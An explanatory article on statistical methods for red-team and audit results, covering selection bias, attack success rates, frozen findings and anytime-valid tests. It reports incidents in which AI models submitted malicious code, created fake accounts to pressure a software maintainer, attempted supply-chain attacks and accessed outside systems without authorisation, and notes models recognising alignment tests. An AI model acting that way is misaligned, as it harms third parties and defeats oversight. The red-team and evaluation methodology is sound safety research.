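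An analyst who knows something about the rule can still use some of the earlier data. Many rules depend only on differences between options, so adding the same amount to every option's result would not change any decision. Chen and Andrews call such rules location-invariant and show that the sum of all the earlier results, weighted by their precision, then remains usable. If the options have equal variances, this sum is the total number of failures. The sum is independent of the differences between options, so a decision based only on those differences can't bias it.

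In the next example, a team tests two framings, and we assume each outcome has a variance of 0.12. The team reports the fiction framing because it had the worst results in the first batch.

| | First batch | Last batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 22 of 100 | 21 of 150 |
| Role-play | 10 of 100 | 6 of 50 |

The failure rates estimated from the last batch are 14% for fiction and 12% for role-play. At those rates, the first batch should have had 14 + 12 = 26 failures, but it had 32. This suggests the last batch's rates are a little too low, so the formula raises the estimate for fiction by 0.9 points.

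| Method | Estimate for fiction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both batches pooled, ignoring the selection | 17.2% | 12.9% to 21.5% |
| Last batch only | 14.0% | 8.5% to 19.5% |
| Last batch and the earlier total | 14.9% | 9.7% to 20.0% |

Adding the total has the same effect on the interval's width as increasing the last batch's fiction cases from 150 to 175.

The analyst can recover more if the rule is a set of known inequalities, as in the polyhedral lemma. Chen and Andrews simulated experiments with four batches of 200 trials and three options with the same true value. In one version, 80% of each later batch went to the option with the highest average so far and 10% to each of the others. The analyst then reported the option that did best in the first three batches.

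| Method | Intervals that missed | Median length, relative to last batch only |
|---|---|---|
| Last batch only | 5.1% | 1.00 |
| Last batch and the earlier total | 5.0% | 0.95 |
| Known inequalities | 5.0% | 0.79 |
| The method from *Inference for Batched Bandits* | 7.0% | 0.66 |
| An anytime-valid interval | 0.5% | 1.37 |

The last two methods weren't designed for an option chosen from the results. The anytime-valid interval still rarely missed, but it was the longest.

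Knowing the rule doesn't always help further. Thompson sampling, the kind of rule CART uses to choose categories, in its standard form gives each option a share equal to the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Chen and Andrews proved that when the reported option is fixed in advance and the stopping decision adds no information, the shares reveal so much about the earlier differences that only the total again remains, and even a perfect log of the algorithm would add nothing to it.

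### Batches and options in a red-team exercise

In a red-team exercise, an option is a recipe for producing probes, such as "take a random request from this pool and put it in this fictional frame". A batch is a set of probes for which the team chose the recipes, and how many probes each would produce, before seeing any of the answers. An exploratory week followed by a planned test has two batches, and the planned test is the last one.

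The comparison works less well for a team that adapts after every answer. CART updates its memory after each round, so each of its batches contains one probe, and an interval based on the last batch would use a single yes-or-no result. The recipes also change as testers get better at writing fictional frames, so the same label may cover a weak attack in the first week and a strong one in the third. The developer may also patch the system during that time. The earlier total is usable only if each option keeps the same failure rate throughout. An interval based on the last batch doesn't require failure rates to stay the same between batches.

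Red teams also tend to follow rules that depend on absolute results. A rule such as "drop any framing with no failures in ten tries" isn't location-invariant, because raising every failure rate equally would change which framings survive. Under such a rule, the analyst can't use the earlier total without knowing the full rule.

Even within the last batch, the probes have to be independent, and they aren't if the system retains information from previous conversations or the team edits the recipe halfway through. A log can reveal these problems, but it can't turn a finished round-by-round search into batches. The team can still run one more batch by keeping the finding fixed and testing it on fresh cases.

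### A campaign is one trial

Kaur treats the whole campaign as the unit of evidence. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the previous answer, has run one trial of their procedure. The probes depend on each other and come from changing distributions, so the binomial formula doesn't apply. To get a second trial, someone has to run the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first run.

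Suppose five independent campaigns of 100 probes each find no failures. Treating the probes as 500 independent prompts gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the share of prompts that fail. Treating each campaign as one observation gives an upper bound of 45% on a different quantity, the probability that a determined tester's campaign breaks the system.

A single campaign can nevertheless be strong evidence. In Kaur's invented example, a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the procedure fails, the odds that the system is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were, because it fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones. A tester using a fixed benchmark to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a system failure to get equally strong evidence. But if the procedure also succeeds against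 85% of acceptable systems, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. A team therefore needs to test its procedure on reference models of both kinds to learn how often it succeeds against each. Kaur notes that laboratories rarely publish these success rates.

The rule "one trial, not a hundred" is right for binomial intervals but too strict as a general limit on the evidence from the probes. Each answer still gives new information about how the system responds to that probe, whatever led the team to write it. Anytime-valid methods can use this information without assuming the probes are independent.

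*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software that tunes prompts, between the winning prompt's score in the search and how well the tuning procedure would do on new tasks if someone ran it again. For an automated attacker, these correspond to the best attack's success rate in the search and the success rate to expect from another run. The paper's method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of prompts when the search ends and evaluates it on a separate pool of tasks. It corrects for choosing among the shortlisted prompts, but its guarantee treats the shortlist as fixed, so it doesn't cover how much the shortlist would change if the search ran again.

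### What an attack success rate measures

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce harmful output. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this rate is useful for comparisons only if it estimates a property of a wider population. They define that population by a threat model that specifies what counts as success, how the attacker's goals are distributed, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as access to the system and available computing power.

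They argue that two rates can be compared if they estimate comparable quantities and each study measures its quantity accurately. They show that the first condition fails in Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an older open-weight model. One attack had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. For the first attack, the researchers collected 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the response that scored highest for harmfulness was harmful. For the second, they collected one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 responses will be harmful. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

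The same system can have different measured success rates depending on how many responses the red team samples per request. If every request in a slice has a 12% chance of a harmful response on each independent attempt, the one-response success rate is 12%, but the best-of-ten rate is 72%. If instead 12% of requests always fail and the rest never do, both rates are 12%. An analyst therefore can't convert one rate into the other without the results of repeated attempts at each request.

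Chouldechova and colleagues also tried plain repetition as an attack. They sent 160 requests to a version of Llama 2 with no special wording and sampled 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. Chu and colleagues tested 17 specially designed attacks on the same requests, and the best reached 88%, although they used a different judge.

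Accurate measurement also requires requests that match the stated goal. One category in that study covered political activities that OpenAI's policy prohibited, but Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of the category's ten requests. A high success rate there may show that the system answers acceptable questions. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between systems, as they do between slices. In one example that Chouldechova and colleagues constructed, two systems both produce harmful output half the time, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

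Detailed logs can repair some of this. If a study kept every response, an analyst can recalculate a best-of-392 rate as a one-response rate, or apply a better judge. But an adaptive team picks its goals as it goes, and analysts can't tell from the logs what population those goals represent. Kaur makes the same point about tests that find no failures. They limit the failure rate only for prompts like those tested, because the harmful cases could come from prompts that are rare in the test but common in real use. One reproducible transcript is still enough to prove that a particular failure exists.

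### Asking one stored test set too many questions

Unlike a red team with access to a live system, an auditor with only a stored test set can't collect new answers, and choosing new slices based on earlier results from the same data can produce an interval that misses the true failure rate. Suppose the set has 1,000 cases, the true failure rate is 12%, and each case has 200 yes-or-no attributes that have nothing to do with failure. The auditor looks up which side of each attribute has the higher observed failure rate, then defines a new slice of all cases that fall on the worse side for most attributes. This slice's observed failure rate works out to about 21%. A Bonferroni interval that allows for all 401 slices the auditor looked at still starts at about 14%, above the true rate. The interval fails because this correction assumes a list of slices fixed in advance, and the auditor built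 the last slice from the results for the first 400.

One remedy is to limit how much the answers reveal. If an auditor gets ten yes-or-no answers and then picks a slice by a fixed rule, there are at most 2^10, or 1,024, slices that the rule could have picked. A Bonferroni correction for all of them gives 7.0% to 29.0% for 36 failures in 200. With 20 answers there are about a million possible slices, and the interval is roughly 3% to 33%. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, develop this argument and also present Thresholdout, a method that makes a confirmation sample reusable:

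1. The auditor explores one part of the data freely, while software guards the other part.
2. For each question, the software calculates the answer in both parts and compares the difference with a threshold plus random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, the software returns the answer from the explored part. The auditor learns only that the two parts roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, the software returns the guarded part's answer with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
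5. When the budget reaches zero, the software stops answering.

The noise ensures that no single guarded case has much influence on what the auditor sees, a property called differential privacy. The auditor therefore can't learn enough about chance patterns in the guarded part to define a slice that fits them. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of guarded cases, as long as the number of answers that count against the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of guarded cases. The guarantee assumes that the guarded cases are independent draws from one population, so a red team's own transcript can't serve as the guarded part.

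For m questions, a budget of B, a maximum error of τ and a failure probability of β, one form of the theorem guarantees the answers if the guarded part has at least

n = 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ²

cases. For 100 questions, errors of at most 5 points, 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget of 1, this is about 5.5 million. Giving each question its own fresh cases would take about 166,000 in total under a standard worst-case bound.

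Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, tightened these guarantees but found they still beat simple splitting only when both the dataset and the number of questions are large. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of questions with splitting, but only with its square root with added noise, though from a much higher starting point. In their alternative, Guess and Check, the analyst guesses an answer and a margin of error by any method, then checks the guess on held-out data. A guess that passes reveals very little about that data, while one that fails widens later margins. In their experiments, this improved on the worst-case guarantees by orders of magnitude and beat splitting even for modest samples.

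In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use Guess and Check to tune the instructions of a language model that filters out attacks. Their software repeatedly rewrites the instructions and checks each version against stored attacks, stopping if the budget runs out. In all twelve prompt-injection settings, where attackers try to insert their own instructions, the software found a version it could certify. The share of attacks that this version missed on separate test data never exceeded the chosen limit.

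The guarantee still holds when a developer keeps adapting the filter to the same stored attacks. Jawad and colleagues state that it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the filter. They tested filters against such an attacker, allowing up to 100 attempts per case and counting a miss if any attempt got through. With a 10% limit, their filter missed at most 7% of cases, while one tuned by a standard optimizer missed 80% within 40 attempts. The guarantee did not cover their filter's result, because the stored attacks are a sample of single attempts and the attacker's repeated attempts come from a different population.

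## Freezing a red-team finding and measuring it afresh

A red team that still has access to the system can measure its finding on answers that had no influence on the search. The team stops changing the finding, defines which inputs the finding covers and collects a new sample of those inputs. This sample is the last batch in Chen and Andrews's sense, so an ordinary confidence interval is valid however the team found the problem.

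Suppose a team has spent two weeks testing a medical assistant and notices that the assistant tends to recommend unsafe doses when somebody asks in Tamil and claims to be a nurse. The assistant gave unsafe answers to 9 of 12 such questions.

### The protocol

1. Stop the search. Nobody edits the finding from now on, and the 12 attempts stay out of the final count.
2. Fix the model version, the settings and the grading rule.
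3. Turn the finding into a slice by writing down how to generate new members.
4. Set the number of cases.
5. Draw fresh cases, run them and grade them.
6. Report every result, including technical errors and findings that didn't hold up.

The settings include the system prompt, amount of randomness, available tools, conversation length and number of responses per prompt. Kaur points out that a measured harm rate depends on the model, testing procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method. Changing any of the other four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

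The third step, defining a generator, takes the most thought. A generator is a recipe that somebody else could follow to produce new questions. If the team only asks for "more questions like the ones that worked", whoever writes them will drift towards wordings that succeeded. Here the generator randomly picks one of 300 drugs, one of 40 patient descriptions and one of 25 ways of claiming to be a nurse, and a translator puts the result into Tamil. The slice is the set of 300,000 questions this can produce.

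Each case is a separate random draw, so the cases are independent evidence about those 300,000 questions, even though many share a drug or an opening line. They would be clustered if used as evidence about other ways of claiming to be a nurse.

The sample size depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For an interval of about ±5 percentage points, the team needs roughly 384 cases if the failure rate is 50%, and 316 if it is 29%. The team can run only 200 cases, and it runs all of them regardless of the early results.

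### What 58 failures in 200 describe

The assistant gives an unsafe answer in 58 of the 200 fresh cases, or 29%, with an exact 95% interval of 22.8% to 35.8%. The same formula applied to the original 9 failures in 12 gives 42.8% to 94.5%, so the two intervals don't overlap.

Luck in selecting this finding explains part of the drop from 75%, but probably not all of it. If the team had tried 20 framings 12 times each, all with a true failure rate of 29%, the highest observed rate would have averaged about 54%. Even with 100 such framings, only 12% of searches would produce one with at least 9 failures. The questions have probably changed too. During the search, the team wrote them around drugs and phrases that had already produced failures, while the generator covers all 300 drugs equally. Running the original 12 questions again would help separate the two explanations.

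The interval describes the average failure rate over the generator's questions, so its upper end is not a limit on how badly the assistant can behave. The assistant may fail some of the 300,000 questions every time, and there may be worse framings that nobody tried. One reproduced failure is strong evidence that the assistant can produce an unsafe dose. Kaur calculates that it multiplies the odds that the assistant can do so by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would report such a failure from a system incapable of it. If ε is 2%, the odds rise 50-fold.

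Nor is 29% the failure rate that real nurses would encounter. Suppose 60 of the 300 drugs are common, and the 200 cases divide as follows:

| | Failures | Share of test cases | Share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common drugs | 2 of 40 (5%) | 20% | 90% |
| Rare drugs | 56 of 160 (35%) | 80% | 10% |

Weighted by what nurses really ask, the failure rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35%, or 8%. That estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, because it rests mostly on two failures in 40 cases. It also assumes that the model fails as often on real questions about a common drug as on generated ones. To estimate the rate for all users, the team would need to know what share of conversations are Tamil dosage questions from people who say they are nurses. The test can't supply these figures, but the developer may have them.

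### Responses, prompts and campaigns

The team could have drawn something other than new questions. It could have sent one successful question again and again, or asked other teams to start from nothing. The results might look like this:

| Drawn afresh | Result | Exact 95% interval | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to one question | 41 of 50 | 68.6% to 91.4% | How often this exact wording gets an unsafe answer |
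| Questions from the generator | 58 of 200 | 22.8% to 35.8% | How often this family of questions does |
| Whole campaigns | 2 of 5 | 5.3% to 85.3% | How often such a team finds a family with a rate above 20% |

All three results could be true of the same assistant. The rate for one question matters if people might copy that question from a website. The rate for the family shows whether the problem extends beyond a few wordings, and the rate for campaigns shows how easily somebody else could find a similar weakness. To estimate the campaign rate, the team has to define success beforehand and measure each campaign's best finding on fresh cases.

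Red-team campaigns can differ enormously. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) ran automated searches for text that would make a language-model judge accept a maths answer containing no solution. They ran 18 searches for each combination of judge and prompt layout, using three attacker models with six random seeds each. Each search used 20 test items, and they then measured its best finding on 60 others.

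With GPT-5.4 as the judge and the simplest layout, the findings succeeded on 28% of the new items on average, but the standard deviation across searches was 36 points. Chance variation in a sample of 60 items would account for only about 6 points. Most of the spread therefore came from differences in what the searches found, and testing one finding on thousands of items would not have revealed that variation. Even 18 searches provide limited evidence about attackers in general, because they involved only three attacker models.

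### Choosing among several frozen findings

Selection bias returns if the team freezes several findings and then reports the one with the highest failure rate on fresh cases. Suppose it froze eight, drew 200 fresh cases for each, and the nurse finding had the most failures, at 58 (29%). If all eight had a true failure rate of 25%, the highest measured rate would average about 29%, so this result would be quite ordinary.

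A Bonferroni correction for eight findings widens the exact interval from 22.8%–35.8% to 20.6%–38.5%. The correction only has to cover the frozen findings, not everything the team tried during the search. The team can avoid the correction by naming its headline finding before drawing the fresh cases, or by measuring the worst of the eight again on another new sample.

A team can also select results less visibly, by rewriting the generator and measuring again because 29% was disappointing. Each new sample gives a valid estimate for its own generator, but the highest of several results is biased upward. If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the team can give the first interval an error rate of 2.5% and halve the rate for each later version, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The third version gets 0.625%, the same as each of the eight findings above, so 58 failures in 200 would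 again give an interval of 20.6% to 38.5%. The report has to include the abandoned versions.

### How much findings shrink

A finding shrinks more when measured afresh if the search scored it on few attempts. In the example of 20 equal framings, the best framing's score overstates its true rate by about 25 points with 12 attempts each, but would overstate it by only about 9 points with 100 attempts each. Luck should also cause little shrinkage when the system gives nearly the same answer every time, because the scores then vary little by chance.

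Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, adaptively optimised inputs for 510 cases against one fixed model version. They then tested the selected inputs on five fresh calls per case and counted a case as a success if at least three calls succeeded. The average score rose by 0.041 in the search and 0.035 on the fresh calls, and the final success rate was 3.9% on the search calls and 3.5% on the fresh ones.

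Other teams can't use these small drops to correct their own search results. A human team that tries each idea a few times has much noisier scores, and its generator may cover a wider range of prompts than the search did.

### Turning an incident into a rate

Replaying a real incident is another way to measure a striking case. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing whether AI models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

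UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Actions within a run are related, so the run is the better unit to count. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of them.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then resumed the incident, with simulated tools, from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, for example that the maintainer was a real person. They ran each of nine versions 25 times, and also tested a version with an explicit instruction not to attack. Finally, they ran new simulated scenarios of the same kind.

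| Runs of Mythos 5 | Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, any unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 | 10% to 36% |
| Resumed incident, 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 | 86% to 100% |
| Resumed incident, clarifications and instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 | 3% to 31% |
| New scenarios | 60% of 500 | 50% to 70% |

Every replay started with an attack already under way, so the 25 out of 25 result shows that the attack wasn't a fluke once the model had reached that point, but not how often the model gets there. The grading of the replays also counted preparations for an attack, while the figure for new scenarios counts only attempts to deliver malicious code.

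The new scenarios are closer to a generator, since an automated pipeline wrote all 100 of them. Mythos 5 went through each one five times. The 50% to 70% interval assumes that the five runs of a scenario always agreed, so there are only 100 independent cases. If all 500 runs were independent, the interval would be 56% to 64%. Each scenario started with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task, so the 60% is the rate for a model that is already stuck.

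Searches of stored records give very different numbers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines a related problem, Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real outside systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests with possible internet access found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts this scan had missed, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, but the wider search included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Neither figure contradicts the 60%, because the transcripts and the scenarios represent different populations.

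### Patched models and recognised tests

A frozen finding applies to the version tested. If the developer updates the system halfway through the 200 cases, the result is an average over two versions. Running the cases in random order keeps the update from affecting only one kind of question, and repeating a few fixed questions at the start and end may reveal the update.

After a patch, the team can draw another 200 cases from the same generator. If 22 fail, the failure rate has fallen by 18 points, with an approximate 95% interval of 10 to 26 points. But a developer who has seen the generator may have trained the assistant on this family of questions. To find out whether the repair extends beyond that family, another team could write a second generator before the patch, perhaps one with users who claim to be pharmacists, and run it on the assistant before and after the patch.

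The same scenarios can also show whether a new model is worse. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Järviniemi and colleagues compare OpenAI's model, before its release, with two predecessors. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. However, GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real tools.

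Settings can distort comparisons too. Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 8%, but it reached its text length limit in 153 of 200 runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its rate could be higher in longer tests.

A fall in the rate is hard to interpret if the newer model recognises the test. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs of the same 100 scenarios. Counting each scenario once gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of such scenarios in which it would try. But recent Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the scenarios were testing their alignment (whether they act as intended). Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising the test.

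Leaving out the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve this. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards about the purpose of the run, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Some of those answers may have been guesses prompted by the question, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. More test cases would narrow the interval only for behaviour in recognisable tests. To learn what the model does elsewhere, the team needs cases that the model can't distinguish from real use, or records of real use.

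## Tests that stay valid while the search goes on

A team can get an interval for a finding's failure rate by measuring it on fresh cases, but it has to stop changing the finding first. While the search continues, the team can answer the narrower question of whether the system has any slice that breaks a limit. The method for answering it treats every test case as a bet.

### Betting against the system

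Suppose a developer promises that a system answers correctly in at least 83% of cases, which means a failure rate of at most 17%. A skeptic who suspects that the pass rate is really 63% starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on each case. The result multiplies the money as follows:

after a pass: 0.63 / 0.83 = 0.76

after a failure: 0.37 / 0.17 = 2.18

If the true pass rate is exactly 83%, the average multiplier is 0.83 × 0.76 + 0.17 × 2.18 = 1, so the skeptic can't expect to gain. At a pass rate of 90% the average multiplier is 0.90, and the skeptic should expect to lose. The skeptic's money is therefore a running measure of the evidence against the developer's promise, which is the null hypothesis (the claim under test).

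The test rejects the null at the 5% level when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. Four failures in a row take it to 22. Four failures and one pass take it only to 17, so the skeptic has to keep testing.

The threshold comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville called the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). If E_t is the score after t cases and the null is true, then

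P(E_t ≥ 1/α for any t) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the skeptic plans to stop on reaching 20, or after some maximum number of cases. The expected final score is at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 is π, the expected final score is at least 20π, so π can't exceed 1/20. This bound is the same for any maximum, so it also holds for an audit without one. The skeptic can therefore check the score after every case and stop at any point, or continue after disappointing results.

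This freedom means the test needs more failures before it can reject. At a pass rate of 83%, two failures in a row have a probability of 2.9%, so an ordinary test with a sample size fixed at two would already reject. The threshold of 20 is also a little stricter than necessary. In the example, the score jumps from 10.3 after the third failure to 22.4 after the fourth, overshooting the threshold, so the true chance of a false alarm is below 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate lower thresholds that still keep the stated error rate.

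A score of this kind is an e-process. Formally, it is never negative and satisfies

E_P[E_τ] ≤ 1 for every P in the null and every stopping time τ

where E_P is the average if P is the true distribution, and a stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only the results so far. The null usually allows many distributions. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes an e-process as the smallest amount of money across many simultaneous games, one against each distribution. One game is enough in the example, because a pass rate above 83% only makes the bet worse.

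### Letting the auditor choose the next slice

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a search across slices. Its null hypothesis, the "model's null", is that every slice above a minimum size, such as 5% of all inputs, has a pass rate of at least 83%. At each step, the auditor picks a slice for any reason, including the results so far, and draws a random case from it.

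If the null is true, the next case has at least an 83% chance of passing whichever slice the auditor picks. The case's multiplier therefore averages at most 1, and the score remains an e-process. The threshold is 20 whether the auditor tries five slices or five thousand, and the auditor doesn't need to write down a list of slices or a selection rule.

A long search hurts the auditor in another way, by lowering the score on healthy slices. After 17 passes and three failures, the score is down to 0.095. Reaching 20 would then take seven failures in a row, instead of the four needed at the start.

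Zhou and colleagues compare four versions of the score:

| Version | Pass rate the auditor bets on | When betting starts |
|---|---|---|
| LR | Fixed, such as 63% | At the first case |
| LR-UI | Estimated from earlier cases | At the first case |
| SR-LR | Fixed | Money divided among many starting points |
| SR-LR-UI | Estimated from earlier cases | Money divided among many starting points |

LR stands for likelihood ratio, which is a result's probability under the bet divided by its probability at the limit. A fixed bet works well only if the pass rate it assumes is roughly right. On a slice with a true pass rate of 63%, the bet on 63% reaches 20 after roughly 30 cases on average. On a slice with a pass rate of 78%, which also breaks the limit, the same bet usually loses. It breaks even at a pass rate of about 74%. The UI versions, named after universal inference, adjust the bet as results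 come in. They remain valid because the auditor chooses each bet before seeing its result.

The SR versions, named after the statisticians Shiryaev and Roberts, allow for an auditor who needs time to find a weak slice. They set some money aside for bets that start later, so early losses can't use it all up. But each portion is small, so it has to grow more to bring the total to 20.

### Passing an audit

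A low score doesn't show that the system is good, since the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second null hypothesis, the "auditor's null", which states that the strategy will have settled on slices below the limit by the time the auditor has used a budget of m cases. Rejecting it means the system has passed this auditor's test.

They prove that any valid test has at most a 5% chance of passing a system before the budget of m cases is spent, even if the system deserves to pass. This is because an auditor who finds a weak slice at case m could have had exactly the same first m − 1 results as one who never finds any.

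From case m onward, the auditor bets in the other direction with a second test. If the bet is on a pass rate of 93%, each pass multiplies the new score by 0.93/0.83, or 1.12, and each failure by 0.07/0.17, or 0.41. The score reaches 20 after 27 passes in a row, and every failure adds about eight more passes to that requirement. With a budget of 40, a system could pass after 66 cases at the earliest, although four bad answers at the start would be enough to fail it. Each test can use the full 5% error allowance because their nulls can't both be true.

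Passing is equivalent to robustness only if the auditor's choices eventually settle on slices below the limit whenever a weak slice exists. This condition is demanding, though some learning algorithms meet it in theory. Even then, the equivalence holds only as the budget grows without bound. With a finite budget, passing shows only that the auditor picked at least one adequate slice at case m or later.

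Robustness is even harder to certify because any large enough set of inputs counts as a slice, even if nobody could describe it. Suppose a system always gives the same answer to the same input and fails on 1% of inputs. Those failures plus another 4% of inputs form a slice of the minimum size with a pass rate of 80%, so the system falls below the 83% limit. An auditor could find this slice only by predicting individual failures.

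Rejecting the model's null is more informative than this definition suggests, because it is evidence that at least one of the slices the auditor tested is below the limit, and the auditor can describe those slices. Until the auditor bets on a slice below the limit, the multipliers still average at most 1, so the chance that the score reaches 20 before then is at most 5%.

### Two experiments

Zhou and colleagues first altered GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. They simulated right and wrong answers, keeping accuracy in biology and physics at 85% or more, which was also the limit, and varying it in chemistry:

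| Setting | Accuracy in chemistry |
|---|---|
| Large weakness | 25% to 40% |
| Medium weakness | 50% to 75% |
| Small weakness | 60% to 77% |
| No weakness | 92% to 96% |

Their automated auditor wasn't given the subjects. After each answer, it retrained small neural networks to predict the system's accuracy from a question's text, then looked for the questions with the lowest predicted accuracy. Each audit used up to 250 cases, and they ran 100 audits per setting.

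SR-LR-UI detected the weakness most often among the versions used with this auditor. Dividing the money among starting points helped when the bets were adjustable but made little difference when they were fixed. An auditor who knew the weak slice from the start needed only 15 to 25 cases. Strategies fixed in advance, such as sampling evenly across known groups, did much worse and often passed systems that had a weakness. Those verdicts were correct because the auditors hadn't found the problem, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence of robustness.

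No method reported a weakness when there was none. This is a fairly easy test for false alarms, because every question in that case had at least an 85% chance of a correct answer. The score would have been valid even if the auditor had picked individual questions instead of drawing them from a slice. Chemistry also makes up 42% of the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how the auditor would do with a weak slice near the 5% minimum.

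The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. People had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, for 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy in single categories ranged from 58% to 100%. With the limit at 83%, SR-LR-UI again detected a failure most often and with the fewest cases, apart from an auditor who had been told which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor learned to sample inaccurate categories more often; the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

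Eleven of the 28 categories were below the limit, so there were many failures to find. Each category makes up 3.6% of the comparisons, less than the 5% minimum for a slice, so the failing slice had to include cases from more than one category. The test doesn't identify which categories.

### Where the cases come from

The score is valid only if the auditor draws each case at random from the chosen slice, with each kind of input as likely to be drawn as it is to occur among the slice's real inputs. Hand-written attacks do not meet this condition.

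In the medical assistant example, the bet on 63% would turn the red team's original 9 failures in 12 into a score of about 480, but that score is not evidence that any slice of real use breaks the limit. The team wrote those questions to provoke failures, and a skilled tester could find enough bad questions to get that result even in a slice with a 95% pass rate.

Generated cases have a milder version of this problem. Zhou and colleagues advise describing such an audit in terms of the generator used. If the score reaches 20, the system does badly on some group of the generator's inputs, but that group may be rarer than 5% in real use. If the system passes, the auditor can say only that they found no weakness in the generator's version of the population.

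Related cases can also cause false alarms. Suppose 17% of a slice's templates always fail and the rest never do, so the slice's failure rate is exactly at the limit. An auditor who picks one template at random and tests four variants of it has a 17% chance of reaching a score of 22. Drawing a new template for each test avoids this problem.

Even a valid rejection doesn't tell the team the failure rate of the worst slice. An audit that stops after four failures in a row has an observed failure rate of 100%, and the failures may have come from four different slices. To get an interval, the team still has to fix the definition of a slice it found and test that slice on new data, or track results for slices that it defined before testing them.

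### Intervals for a slice that stays fixed

If the slice is fixed but the number of cases isn't, the auditor can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, updated after each case, that satisfies

P(p is in C_t for every t) ≥ 1 − α

where p is the slice's true failure rate and C_t is the interval after t cases. An ordinary interval promises this for only one sample size, chosen in advance. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that the definition is equivalent to having the right coverage under every possible stopping rule.

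One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against every possible failure rate at once and keep the rates that the bets haven't yet refuted. *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (2020) gives a version for pass/fail data. If the money is spread evenly over all alternative rates, the score against a rate p after s failures in n cases is

1 / [(n + 1) × P(s failures in n cases, if the rate is p)]

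The 95% interval contains every p with a score below 20. For 36 failures in 200 cases, it is 10.1% to 28.3%, which is about 1.6 times as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval of 12.9% to 24.0%. Howard and colleagues report that one of their sequences stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes.

This method can also cover the worst slice on a fixed list. With 40 slices, the auditor raises the threshold from 20 to 800, which gives each slice a fortieth of the error allowance. The interval for 36 failures in 200 widens to between 8.4% and 31.5%. The auditor can decide after every case which of the 40 slices to test next, stop at any time and report whichever looks worst. (A related approach, in *A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification* (2026), uses e-processes to decide when there is enough evidence to say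 which option on a fixed list is best. The same question for an audit is which slice is truly the worst, rather than how bad it is.)

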